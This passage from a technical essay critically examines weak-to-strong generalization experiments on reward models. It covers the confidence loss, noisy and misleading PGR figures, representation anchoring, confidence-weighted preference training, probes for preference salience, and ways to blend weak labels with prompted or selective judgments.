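| RAIL | Llama | 89.21 | 91.06 | 90.24 | 87.87 | −2.37 |
| RAIL | Qwen | 89.31 | 91.98 | 88.80 | 88.49 | −0.31 |

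The confidence loss raised accuracy in six settings and lowered it in six. The average change was −0.55 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, so it could be due to chance. Two Llama students, on HelpSteer3 and RAIL, accounted for nearly all of the decline, and without them the average change would be −0.04 points. Both scored below their own supervisors, whereas the naive students did not.

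Le and colleagues did not state the weight of the confidence term, and in one passage they call the method "filtering", which would be a different method. The two large drops may come from a weight that was too high for those datasets, but readers can't check this from the paper.

The amount of noise is also uncertain. Le and colleagues described the accuracies as averages over three seeds, but each of the 36 accuracies they list for PKU-SafeRLHF corresponds to a whole number of correct pairs out of the 1,222 in the test set. Averages of three runs would usually fall between whole numbers, so some of these figures may come from single runs. The standard deviations also look odd, because 0.72 and 0.77 recur throughout the table and none is higher than 0.77. Differences below about one point are too small to rely on.

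The study mainly tested transfer, meaning how well a reward model trained on one dataset ranks pairs from another in the same category. In 24 such tests, the confidence student beat the naive student 9 times and lost 15 times, but averaged 0.1 points better because some of its wins were large. The largest came from the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, which lost 3.83 points on HelpSteer3 itself but gained 6.6 on Anthropic Helpful and 2.8 on UltraFeedback. This student may have avoided learning patterns in its supervisor's labels that were useful only on HelpSteer3. This result did not recur on RAIL, where the Llama student lost accuracy on all three harmlessness datasets.

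Le and colleagues also tested how often the reward models picked the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The confidence loss raised the Llama model's success rate from 45.2 to 47.1 percent after training on HelpSteer3. It made almost no difference after training on Anthropic Helpful and lowered the rate from 53.6 to 52.8 percent after training on UltraFeedback.

### How PGR reached 1,537.5 percent

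For the Qwen student on PKU-SafeRLHF, Le and colleagues reported that the confidence loss recovered 1,537.5 percent of the performance gap. The supervisor's accuracy was 87.97 percent, the ceiling 88.05 and the student 89.20:

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) ÷ (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 ÷ 0.08 = 15.375

On a test set of 1,222 pairs, a gap of 0.08 points is one pair. The ceiling model ranked one more pair correctly than the supervisor, and the student ranked 15 more, so without rounding the PGR would be exactly 1,500 percent. The naive student ranked ten more than the supervisor, for a PGR of about 1,000 percent. A difference of five pairs between the two methods therefore changes the PGR by 500 percentage points.

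The PGR depends on the ceiling's accuracy as much as on the student's. If the ceiling model had ranked two fewer pairs correctly, it would have been one pair below the supervisor, and the same student would have had a PGR of −1,500 percent. The standard deviations given for the supervisor and the ceiling, 0.48 and 0.42 points, are several times the gap between them, so even the sign of the PGR is close to random.

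On Anthropic Harmless, the same student's accuracy was 0.39 points below its supervisor's. Le and colleagues contrast this negative transfer with the student's enormous PGR on the training dataset, and argue that success there can hide failure elsewhere. Both effects are small, though. The student ranked 15 more pairs correctly than its supervisor out of 1,222 on the training dataset, and 9 fewer out of 2,298 on Anthropic Harmless. The naive student gained 1.35 points on Anthropic Harmless, which is a better reason to think that the confidence loss hurt transfer in this setting.

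The problem extends beyond this dataset. In half of the twelve settings, the supervisor and the ceiling were less than 2.5 points apart, so a one-point change in student accuracy moved PGR by more than 40 points. Several students also beat their ceilings, which can happen if the ceiling model overfits over three passes. Accuracy differences are therefore more reliable than PGR for comparing methods on this data.

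### Whether OpenAI's failure appears in open models

The results on open datasets best support the conclusion that the confidence loss has no dependable effect. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's improvement on HH-RLHF is the best evidence that it helps, but the same student lost accuracy on CAI-Harmless. The best evidence of harm is the two large Llama drops, though the same pair of Llama models gained slightly on Anthropic Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. These results match OpenAI's if OpenAI saw neither improvement nor decline, but not if it saw a consistent drop.

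The starting points also differed. OpenAI's naive reward models recovered about 10 percent of the gap, which left a lot of room for improvement. Le and colleagues' naive Llama students recovered between 32 and 146 percent, and in five of the twelve settings they already beat the ceiling, so a method for closing the gap could add little in those cases. The Llama models were also instruction-tuned, while OpenAI's were only pretrained, so the Llama models may have already reflected more of what people want from an assistant.

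The results are hard to interpret mainly because the students were not much larger than their supervisors. A confidence objective that gave no benefit on preference data with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 1-billion-parameter supervisor might have given none on sentiment or science questions either. A better test would use a much larger student, vary α, and run the same pair of models on both preference data and these other tasks.

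### Anchoring the student to its pretrained features

Le and colleagues proposed a different way to keep a student from following its supervisor too closely. They suspected that training on weak labels from one dataset pulls the student's internal features toward peculiarities of that dataset. Their method, Representation Anchoring, penalizes this movement. It compares the student's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token, with those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model:

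loss = weak-label loss + λ × average squared distance between hidden states

Le and colleagues measure the distance at the model's final layer, over the tokens of both responses. They set λ to 0.0001, the smallest of the three values they tried and the one that worked best. They discard the frozen copy after training, so the finished reward model takes no extra compute to run.

The anchored students matched the naive students in one of the twelve settings and beat them in the other eleven, by about 1.1 points on average. They also did about 0.9 points better on other datasets. Most of the accuracy lost when moving to another dataset remained, because that loss has little to do with weak labels. Models trained on true labels from one dataset were 5.2 points less accurate on a second dataset than models trained on the second. Weak labels added 1.15 points to this gap with naive training, 1.05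 with the confidence loss and 0.23 with anchoring.

Le and colleagues tested whether other restraints on training would work as well as anchoring, using the Llama models and HelpSteer3. Naive training put the student 1.7 points above its supervisor. Stopping early raised the lead to 2.5 points, a penalty on changes to the model's weights to 2.7, and anchoring to 3.6. Giving the student fewer trainable parameters did not help. However, the weight penalty beat anchoring on transfer to UltraFeedback. Anchoring also did not fix one difficult case, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, which remained 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

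Another test fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features of each trained Llama student, using true HelpSteer3 labels. The classifier reached 75.2 percent accuracy with the anchored student's features, 71.1 percent with the naive student's, and 70.2 percent with the confidence student's. Preference information was therefore easier to extract from the anchored features, though this does not prove that drifting features caused the other students' errors.

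Anchoring and the confidence loss both rely on pretraining. The confidence loss reinforces the student's current answers, while anchoring preserves the features behind those answers and leaves the weak labels to determine how the student should use them. Anchoring could therefore help a student whose features are good but whose early answers are not. The comparison may somewhat favor anchoring, since Le and colleagues searched for a good λ but described no similar search for the confidence weight.

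### Using the supervisor's confidence instead

Other methods rely on how confident the supervisor is. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on 30 percent of a preference dataset and used it to label the remaining pairs. They then gave each pair a weight based on the small model's certainty. If w is the probability that it gives to the response it prefers, the weight is

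C = 2w − 1

A pair with w = 0.55 has a weight of 0.1, and one with w = 0.95 has a weight of 0.9. Afzali and colleagues call this confidence-weighted preference optimization. They used the weighted pairs to train the assistant itself rather than a reward model. Their training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related ones, make the assistant more likely to give preferred responses.

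The measure of success was how often a separate pretrained reward model scored an assistant's response higher than one from the model before preference training. The tests covered two pairs of models, OPT (125 million and 13 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion and 14 billion), on three datasets. In 16 of 18 comparisons, confidence weighting beat an earlier method that treats all weak labels equally, by about 3.4 points on average. It also beat training on human labels for the same response pairs by about 3.3 points.

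These are single runs, and the comparison with the earlier method changes both the labeler and the weights. Afzali and colleagues trained their small model as a reward model, which predicted human choices on HH-RLHF with about 63 percent accuracy, compared with about 52 percent for the earlier method's labeler. Some of the improvement must therefore come from better labels. A cleaner comparison kept the labeler and changed only the weights. The average score of the Qwen models fell from 72.7 to 69.4 percent when the researchers used w as the weight, which counted a complete guess half as much as a certain label.

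The win over human labels also calls for caution. A reward model judged the results, and its scores may not match human preferences. Each assistant also first trained on the responses its own labeler had chosen. If the assistant trained on human labels started from a better model, it had less room to improve on this measure.

OpenAI's naive reward models already made some use of the supervisor's confidence, because they trained on its probabilities as soft labels. Let w be the supervisor's probability for the response it prefers, and let m be the student's score lead for that response. The gradient pushing m upward is w − σ(m) with soft labels and (2w − 1)(1 − σ(m)) with weighted labels. When the student has no preference yet, m is 0 and both equal w − 0.5. As training continues, soft labels stop pushing m upward once the student is as confident as the supervisor, while weighted labels keep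 pushing the student toward certainty.

Part of Afzali and colleagues' gain may therefore come from information that the earlier method discarded when it converted probabilities into hard labels. Their approach also cannot correct a supervisor's confident mistakes. If the supervisor gives the wrong response a probability of 0.95, that pair gets almost full weight, and unlike the confidence loss, their loss has no term that lets the student's own prediction offset the supervisor's label.

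## Where the student's own predictions come from in reward modeling

The confidence loss can help only if the student's own predictions carry information that the weak labels lack. It may have failed on preference data because those predictions carried very little such information. On language tasks, a student could draw it from the starting weights of its output layer and from the features it had learned in pretraining. A reward model probably had only the features, and these may have predicted human preferences poorly.

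### The starting weights of the output layer

A pretrained language model ends in an unembedding layer, which holds one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model multiplies its final hidden state, h, by each vector to compute how likely each token is to come next. Burns and colleagues replaced this layer with a small output head and chose its starting weights differently for the two kinds of task.

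The head for language tasks had two outputs, whose weights began as copies of the vectors for the tokens "0" and "1". If these vectors are u₀ and u₁, the student's prediction before any training is

P(yes) = σ((u₁ − u₀) · h)

The student's initial prediction depends only on how much more likely "1" is than "0" as the pretrained model's next token. A model trained on many marked quizzes may already lean toward "1" after a correct answer, so the student could start with some knowledge of the task.

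The reward head had a single output, and its weights began as a copy of the vector for "an arbitrary token". With u for that vector, and h₁ and h₂ for the hidden states after the two responses, the first prediction is

P(second response preferred) = σ(u · (h₂ − h₁))

If the token were "Tuesday", the untrained reward model would favor whichever response was more likely to precede that word. This preference might correlate with quality by chance, for instance through response length, but it could just as easily favor the worse response.

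If so, the self-labels in reward modeling mostly repeated what the first weak labels had taught the student. This is an inference, since OpenAI published nothing about the self-labels on this task. Training on the weak labels would replace the student's meaningless initial scores during the warm-up. If the schedule was the same as for language tasks, a large student's answers would begin to become fixed after it had trained on only about an eighth of the weak labels.

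The prompting experiments give some reason to think that the language head started with useful knowledge, at least in the largest models. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted pretrained models with written instructions, such as to respond with 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy was poor for most model sizes but rose sharply for the largest. The largest students also gained the most from the confidence loss, but they had a higher α and better features, which might also explain the gain. Burns and colleagues describe the instructions only for prompting. If fine-tuning used none, the vector for "1" may have had much less to do with correctness.

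Other results suggest that a student can do well without a meaningful starting head. Burns and colleagues first saw the confidence loss work with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of a frozen model. They trained new heads for these probes and did not state the starting weights, but if the weights were random or zero, the loss helped even though the heads began with no prior knowledge.

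In an experiment on images, good features were also enough for a naively trained student to outperform its supervisor. The researchers used labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy, to train a new linear head on a DINO model, which had learned from images without any labels. The student reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent for the DINO model with true labels.

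A poor starting head could also damage those features. The 2024 paper *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* warns that a randomly initialized reward head can distort what a model learned in pretraining, and it proposes continuing to train the model on text generation alongside the preference data. OpenAI's arbitrary vector may cause similar damage. But when Burns and colleagues tried a standard remedy, training the head on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole model, it did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. They did not say whether they tried it on preference data.

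Small differences in how a reward model computes its reward can greatly affect how well it generalizes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared reward models that have a linear head with ones that derive the reward from the probabilities of the response's tokens. The models that used token probabilities generalized worse, even with the same data, loss and language model, because they relied more on superficial features of individual tokens. OpenAI's reward models already had a linear head, so this result does not explain their failure.

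Researchers could easily test the effect of the starting weights by initializing the reward head with the vector for "good" minus the vector for "bad" and leaving everything else unchanged. If the confidence loss then helped, the arbitrary token would probably be the cause of the original failure; otherwise, the problem would more likely lie in the features.

### Salience and how to measure it

Burns and colleagues conjectured that the baseline was low because comparing responses may not be "naturally or saliently represented" in base models. They call a task salient if the relevant distinction is prominent in the model's internal features and therefore easy to bring out.

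Tracking whether a reviewer liked a film helps a model predict the next words of the review, so training on reviews makes sentiment prominent. Tracking which of two replies a paid labeler would choose is much less useful for predicting the next words of a conversation. A base model has to continue bad answers as well as good ones, and it may represent helpfulness, accuracy, tone and length separately, without any single feature that combines them the way a labeler does.

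Whether the task is salient to the student affects both naive training and the confidence loss. If it is, a few noisy labels can point the student to the right feature, because few other prominent features fit those labels equally well. Otherwise, the first weak labels may lead the student to a simpler feature that the supervisor also relied on, such as length, and the student's own labels would then reinforce that wrong feature.

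Burns and colleagues considered two measures of salience: how easily a prompt gets the model to do the task, and how accurately a linear probe can do it. A linear probe can succeed only if a single direction in the hidden states separates the answers. On a selection of language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82 percent. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels first raised the probe's accuracy to 78 percent, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the hidden states.

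They reported these probe results for language tasks only. The same measurements on ChatGPT preference data would have tested their conjecture directly.

A probe trained on true labels is also an imperfect measure, because with enough labels it can find an accurate but weakly represented direction that a student trained on noisy labels might never find. A stricter measure would look for the distinction without using labels.

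### Reading preferences from hidden states

Later probe studies on public data suggest that a linear probe can predict human preferences from a model's hidden states, but only weakly. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes on 32,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, using the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. On 8,000 other pairs, a linear probe picked the preferred reply 61.5 percent of the time. Choosing the longer reply was right 51.8 percent of the time, so the probe was using more than length.

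Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has had further training, so it is an imperfect substitute for the base models OpenAI used. In an earlier version of the experiment, Kirin got 55.5 percent with the base model and 56.5 percent with the Thinking model, a difference that could be due to chance. That version cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ, and its results for the Thinking model were four to five points too low. If the same correction applies to the base model, its figure would be about 60 percent.

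The probe's 11.5 points above chance are a weak result compared with the language tasks, where probes achieved 22 of the 32 points above chance that fine-tuning did, or about 69 percent. On the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's data, the 8-billion-parameter models that Le and colleagues fine-tuned on true labels reached about 72 percent accuracy. That is 22 points above chance, about twice the probe's gain. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and design, and preferences might be much easier to read from a model as large as GPT-4.

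Sixty percent is also close to the accuracy of OpenAI's weakest reward-model supervisors, although on different data. A student that could predict no better than this from its features would have little basis for correcting its supervisor. The probe was also trained on 32,000 true labels, which a weak-to-strong student never gets.

Kirin found that a small nonlinear network scoring each reply separately reached 64.9 percent accuracy, so the hidden states contain information about preferences that a linear probe misses. A network that took in both replies together did only 0.7 points better, which is too small a difference to show whether it had an advantage. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in representing the quality of a single reply than in comparing two. The work is a preprint by one author, who has withdrawn much higher figures from its first version. The highest, 95.2 percent,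 arose mostly because the network had learned to favor the first reply and the test pairs always put the preferred reply first.

Chat models that have to answer a question about two responses give a very different result. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, showed a model both responses, followed by a sentence naming one as better. They ran each example twice, once naming each response, and subtracted one run's hidden states from the other's. They then found the direction along which these differences varied most, which requires no labels.

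For Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of chatbot answers, this direction roughly separated the pairs by which answer people preferred. A probe built this way and one trained on true labels both scored around 0.8, where 1 is perfect, so response quality was salient in the strict sense.

All the models in that study had gone through instruction tuning and usually some form of preference training, so they had already learned from people's judgments of responses. The study also prompted them to compare responses, whereas a reward model processes one response at a time without a question about it. The result is weak evidence about base models, though it shows that training can make response quality prominent.

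In the same study, true labels improved the probes more on subjective judgments of text quality, such as coherence, than on commonsense questions. Maiya and colleagues suggested that models learn objective tasks more easily in pretraining, but need labels to learn the tastes of particular raters. Human preferences between chatbot replies are probably more like the judgments of text quality.

Burns and colleagues probed only the final layer, and preferences might be easier to read in other layers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to test this. At each layer, the method subtracts the hidden state at the end of the rejected response from the one at the end of the preferred response, and trains a separate probe on these differences. Applying it to a base model before and after fine-tuning on conversations could show whether the fine-tuning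 makes preferences more prominent.

### Fine-tuning on conversations without their ratings

OpenAI's evidence for the salience conjecture comes from generative fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues took the ChatGPT comparison data, discarded the human preferences, and trained the base models to predict the text of every response, including those that labelers had ranked worst. They then trained the students on weak labels, and PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the best moment, which requires true labels to identify, PGR reached about 30 to 40 percent, close to the results of naive training on language tasks and chess.

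The extra generative fine-tuning also improved the models trained on true labels, so the researchers compared the students with a ceiling model that had received it too. Some distortion remains, because the supervisor in the main experiment had not. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 62 percent, the student's 62.8 and the ceiling's 70, for a PGR of 10 percent. If generative fine-tuning adds one point to both large models, PGR becomes 1.8 ÷ 9, or 20 percent. A general improvement in the large models could therefore produce a gain of this size, even if the student had not become any better at overcoming the supervisor's errors.

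Burns and colleagues ran another version in which the supervisors received the same extra training, and PGR improved there too. The mismatch therefore probably does not account for the whole gain.

Leakage is a more serious concern. The responses could come from humans or from stronger models, so a student that learns to reproduce them may learn what high-quality answers look like, even without seeing the ratings. People supervising a superhuman model would have no superhuman answers to train it on. Burns and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested collecting responses only from weaker models, but left that for future work.

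The gain may also come from something other than salience. A base model has seen few conversations in ChatGPT's format, and generative fine-tuning could make its features more stable on this kind of text. It could also make the student slower to copy its supervisor's mistakes. But if that were its only benefit, stopping training at the ideal moment should have achieved most of the gain. Without generative fine-tuning, stopping early added only about 5 points to PGR, and the two methods together did much better than either alone. Generative fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved what the student learned in the first place, as the salience conjecture predicts.

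### Overfitting and agreement with the supervisor

Students much larger than their supervisors became more accurate early in training, which suggests that they had some knowledge of their own. Their accuracy then declined before they had seen any pair twice, so they were learning patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing individual labels. Burns and colleagues pointed out that, with unlimited data, naive training should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

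A confidence loss that fixed the student's answers at the best point in training could have prevented this decline, but the benefit would have been hard to detect. The 5 points of PGR from ideal stopping amount to 0.4 points of accuracy when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 8 percentage points.

The student's agreement with its supervisor better indicates how good the student's independent judgments were. In the 2024 version of their paper, Burns and colleagues plot this agreement on pairs the supervisor got wrong, and the axis for reward models runs from 70 to 100 percent. Naive reward models therefore seem to have repeated at least 70 percent of their supervisors' mistakes. The matching axis for language tasks starts at 40 percent, though that plot also includes students trained with the confidence loss.

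We can use this to estimate roughly how often a student was right when it disagreed with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor has 62 percent accuracy and the student has 63 percent. If the student repeats 70 percent of the supervisor's mistakes, it corrects the other 30 percent, which is 11.4 percent of all pairs. Since its accuracy is only one point higher, it must also get wrong 10.4 percent of all pairs that the supervisor got right. The student is then right in about 52 percent of disagreements. If it repeats 90 percent of the mistakes, the same calculation gives 58 percent.

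Both figures are close to the break-even point of 50 percent. They fit the idea that the student had few reliable predictions of its own, but they don't prove it. The figures would also be close to 50 percent if the student had a good sense of quality but human labelers often disagreed about which response in a pair was better.

Larger reward models agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, as on the other tasks, so their greater ability may have made them more independent. Agreement rates alone don't show whether it also made them right more often in the new disagreements, which is what matters for the confidence loss.

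### Testing the explanation

If low salience caused the failure, the confidence loss should work better after generative fine-tuning on conversations. Burns and colleagues reported no experiment that combined the two on preference data. A useful experiment would train four groups of students, one with neither method, one with each method alone, and one with both, and check whether the confidence loss helps more after generative fine-tuning.

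With small students, this experiment might find no benefit even if the explanation is correct. On language tasks, the confidence loss gave large gains only when the student was much bigger than the supervisor, and OpenAI's generative fine-tuning plots only go up to about one hundredth of GPT-4's training compute.

The closest existing evidence, from Le and colleagues' experiments, is unfavorable to this explanation. Their Llama students were instruction-tuned, which should have made response quality more salient than in a base model, yet the confidence loss lowered the students' accuracy on four of six datasets. The students were only eight times the size of their supervisors, so the result does not rule the explanation out, but it suggests that training on conversations is not enough to make the loss work.

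At the end of the warm-up, researchers could also take the pairs on which the self-label contradicts the weak label and count how often the self-label matches the human choice. Doing this for both preference data and a language task would show whether the student's own predictions were worse on preferences when the loss began to depend on them. The measurement requires no additional training, and these experiments already have the true labels it needs.

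## How well prompted models judge response quality

On preference data, the student's early predictions may have contained little beyond what the first weak labels had taught it. Researchers can also test what a pretrained model knows by prompting it, before any fine-tuning, to choose the better of two responses. Accurate answers could correct the weak labels. But if the answers are close to guesses, or depend on something other than quality, the model's own opinion would be a poor training target in any form, which would be a second explanation for the confidence loss's failure.

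### The missing baseline

Burns and colleagues also tested prompts with five labeled examples on seven language tasks. With correct labels, the largest models became competitive with fine-tuning on many of these tasks. With weak labels, they matched or beat students naively fine-tuned on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better. On tasks like these, where the loss worked well, a short prompt could elicit much of what the largest models knew.

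The researchers also ran a prompted baseline for chess, and some students with very weak supervisors chose worse moves than the same pretrained model did without fine-tuning. They published no prompted baseline for reward modeling, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a GPT-4-sized base model would have picked the preferred response 50, 60 or 70 percent of the time. The weakest supervisors scored only slightly above 60 percent, so the prompted model could have been less accurate or more accurate than they were.

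The results on language tasks are a poor guide to the missing figure for judging response quality. Burns and colleagues conjectured that prompting works especially well on tasks a model has probably seen in pretraining. GPT-4's training data probably contained far fewer pairs of chatbot replies with a paid labeler's choice between them than science questions with marked answers, which are common on the web.

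### Accuracy on preference pairs

Developers were already using AI to judge responses before OpenAI's experiment. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, a model compared responses according to written principles, but Burns and colleagues pointed out that the method still began with training on human feedback. UltraFeedback later used GPT-4 to rate responses on several qualities. Both approaches relied on models that had already learned from people's preferences, whereas OpenAI's students were base models.

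Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested base models directly in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The colleagues included Collin Burns and Jan Leike, who had worked on the OpenAI study. The preference task used pairs of assistant responses from the Alpaca dataset. Each prompt gave a query, two responses and the claim that response A was more helpful and harmless than response B, and the model had to complete the prompt with "True" or "False".

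The researchers used a carefully optimized prompt to make base models behave like assistants, but the models' accuracy was "often no better than random guessing" on Alpaca, TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions), and checking solutions to GSM8K math problems. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the first two and the 8-billion-parameter version for GSM8K.

The table shows test accuracy in percent for several ways of getting better performance from these models. The first row is a linear probe fitted to a model's hidden states without labels, using only the rule that a claim and its opposite can't both be true. The other rows are Llama models fine-tuned on labels from different sources.

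| Method | Alpaca | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted without labels | 53.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's judgments | 65.2 | 81.9 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own labels | 65.5 | 92.0 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the base model's own coherent labels | 68.0 | 90.9 | 77.0 |

Preferences have the lowest accuracy in every row. The probe reached only 53 percent on Alpaca, even though the researchers chose the best layer and the better of its two directions after seeing the results. Response quality was therefore not prominent enough for this method to find.

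Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers for each pair from GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, and used the majority answer as the label. A student trained on these labels reached 65.2 percent accuracy, about the same as one trained on a single human annotator's judgment of each pair. Wen and colleagues suggested that the human data used to train commercial models may limit how well those models judge helpfulness and harmlessness. However, GPT-4o's own accuracy may have been higher or lower than the student's.

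These results fit the second explanation for base models of up to 70 billion parameters. A single prompted answer from these models gave almost no information about response quality, while an instruction-tuned model's answers were useful but far from reliable. GPT-4 may have done better, since Burns and colleagues found that prompted accuracy on language tasks rose sharply in their largest models.

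### Order and length

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, for example by favoring whichever response comes first in the prompt. If the responses are in random order, a judge that always picks the first is right half the time. Wen and colleagues saw a related problem when they had a base model label many Alpaca pairs together. Unless they forbade contradictory answers, the model almost always settled on the same answer to every claim, which amounts to always favoring the same position. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

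Prompting the judge twice, with the responses in both orders, and averaging the results removes much of the position bias. Suppose a judge gives a response a 0.85 probability of being better when it appears second, but only 0.45 when it appears first. The average is 0.65, so the judge does favor that response, but much less than the 0.85 suggested. If the judgments depended only on position, the average would be 0.5.

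Length is harder to correct because it sometimes predicts what people prefer. Across their six datasets, Le and colleagues found that the preferred response was the longer one 59 percent of the time in Anthropic Helpful and 56 percent in both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, but only 43 percent in Anthropic Harmless, 38 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF and 34 percent in RAIL. A judge that always picked the longer response would do slightly better than chance on helpfulness and much worse than chance on harmlessness, where a short refusal can be the better answer.

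A weak supervisor trained on true labels can learn whether longer answers tend to be better or worse in its dataset, while a prompted judge has to rely on the assumption about length it already has. If both favor long answers, they will make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much one can correct the other.

### Blending weak labels with prompted judgments

The blended target in OpenAI's confidence loss can be adapted to prompted judgments. Let w be the weak label, as before, and let z be the prompted model's probability that the second response is better, averaged over both orders. A weight β between 0 and 1 sets how much the prompted judgment counts:

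t = (1 − β) · w + β · z

The student then trains with ordinary cross-entropy toward the target t. With w at 0.3, z at 0.65 and β at 0.4, t is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.44. The prompted judgment moves the target closer to 0.5 but doesn't reverse the supervisor's choice.

An overconfident judge would change this result. Suppose the judge is right 65 percent of the time but reports a probability of 0.95. The target becomes 0.18 + 0.38 = 0.56, which favors the judge's answer over the supervisor's even though the judge is no more accurate than before. Researchers would need to check the judge's probabilities against some true labels, or choose a small β.

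Unlike self-labels, prompted judgments stay fixed. Researchers can compute z once, before training, so nothing the student learns from the weak labels can affect it. A self-label changes with the student and may come to repeat the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss also rounds the student's prediction, which turns a slight lean into a firm label. If the student gives the second response 0.52, the weak label is 0.3, α is 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.5, the target is 0.65. A blend with z at 0.52 and the same weight gives 0.41, so a nearly undecided judge does little damage.

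Blending may help more by showing which labels to trust than by correcting them. If a supervisor is right on 62 percent of pairs, a judge is right on 65 percent, and their errors are independent, they agree on 53.6 percent of pairs and are right on about 75 percent of those. On the rest, the judge is right about 53 percent of the time. If each gives only a yes or no, no combination of the two answers can beat the judge's 65 percent. But a student trained on the blend would get stronger targets where the labels are more reliable and weaker ones where they are close to guesses.

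A simple average understates the first effect. If the two sources give the same response 0.62 and 0.65, the average is 0.635. If their errors are independent, the correct figure is about 0.75, found by multiplying the probabilities and rescaling. OpenAI's product loss used this rule with the student's current prediction in place of z. In practice the errors would overlap, because both sources are language models with similar training data. The right target is therefore probably between 0.635 and 0.75.

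Neither Burns and colleagues nor Le and colleagues tested blending a weak supervisor's labels with fixed prompted judgments on preference data. Wen and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o's labels comes closest, but it had no weak supervisor, which corresponds to β = 1, and the judge was a separate commercial model rather than the student before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that prompted judgments alone can train a student about as well as one human label per pair, but it didn't test whether they would add anything to a weak supervisor's labels.

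### Using the student's answers selectively

Another option is to use the student's answer only where it is likely to be right. If it replaces the weak label on a share s of the examples, the accuracy of the training labels changes by

s × (student's accuracy on those examples − supervisor's accuracy on those examples)

High accuracy on the chosen examples is therefore not enough, because the gain depends on how much more accurate the student is than the supervisor on them. Suppose a student is right on 75 percent of the pairs it is most sure about, and these make up 30 percent of the data. If the pairs are easy and the supervisor is right on 73 percent of them, replacing its labels with the student's raises overall label accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. If the supervisor is right on 60 percent of them, the gain is 4.5 points.

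Lang, Huang and Li tried this on three yes-or-no language tasks in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). They trained a classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that the strong model knows the answer to a question. The classifier learned by predicting whether the strong model's answers were right on ARC, a set of science questions with known answers. On the target task, the strong model trained on its own answers to questions where P(IK) was above 0.8.

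For the remaining questions, the researchers combined 90 percent of the original weak label with 10 percent of a weighted average of the labels in the batch, giving more weight to questions with similar hidden states. A confident answer from the student could therefore also affect the labels of related questions.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor. The "naive plus ARC" row is a control in which the student also trained to predict P(IK) but never used the predictions to choose labels.

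| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 83.80 | 78.92 | 79.13 |
| Naive | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Confidence loss | 89.50 | 82.53 | 81.34 |
| Naive plus ARC | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
| Selective | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |
| Strong ceiling | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 |

The selective method did best on all three tasks, beating naive training by about 2.5 points on each. But the control gained 1.9 of those points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA. Much of the improvement therefore came from extra training with true labels on a related dataset, which the naive and confidence-loss students did not have. Choosing and smoothing the labels added between 0.6 and 1.6 points.

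With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss failed on one of these language tasks, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The confidence student reached 62.22 percent, below both the naive student's 65.89 and the supervisor's 64.91. The ceiling was almost 90 percent, so there was plenty of room to improve, and the selective method reached 68.64. A failure like the one on preference data can therefore also occur when the labels are definite answers rather than comparisons of two responses.

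Lang and colleagues' classifier might not transfer to preference data, which they did not test. They measured how well P(IK), the classifier's estimate of whether the model knows the answer, separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. A classifier trained on ARC scored 89 on SciQ, which also consists of science questions, and about 80 on CosmosQA. It scored 64 on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and 48 on GSM8K's math problems, which is no better than chance. Even a classifier trained on GSM8K itself scored only 69.

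For preferences, the obvious training data would be pairs people have already judged. A weak-to-strong experiment could take these from a different dataset, as Lang and colleagues did with ARC. The classifier would then learn when the student agrees with one group of labelers, which may not predict when it agrees with another.

Burns and colleagues instead kept only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60 percent accurate and stopped helping at around 70 to 80 percent. Their weakest reward-model supervisors had accuracies in the range where it helped, but the results they described came from language tasks and chess.

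### Getting coherent labels from a base model

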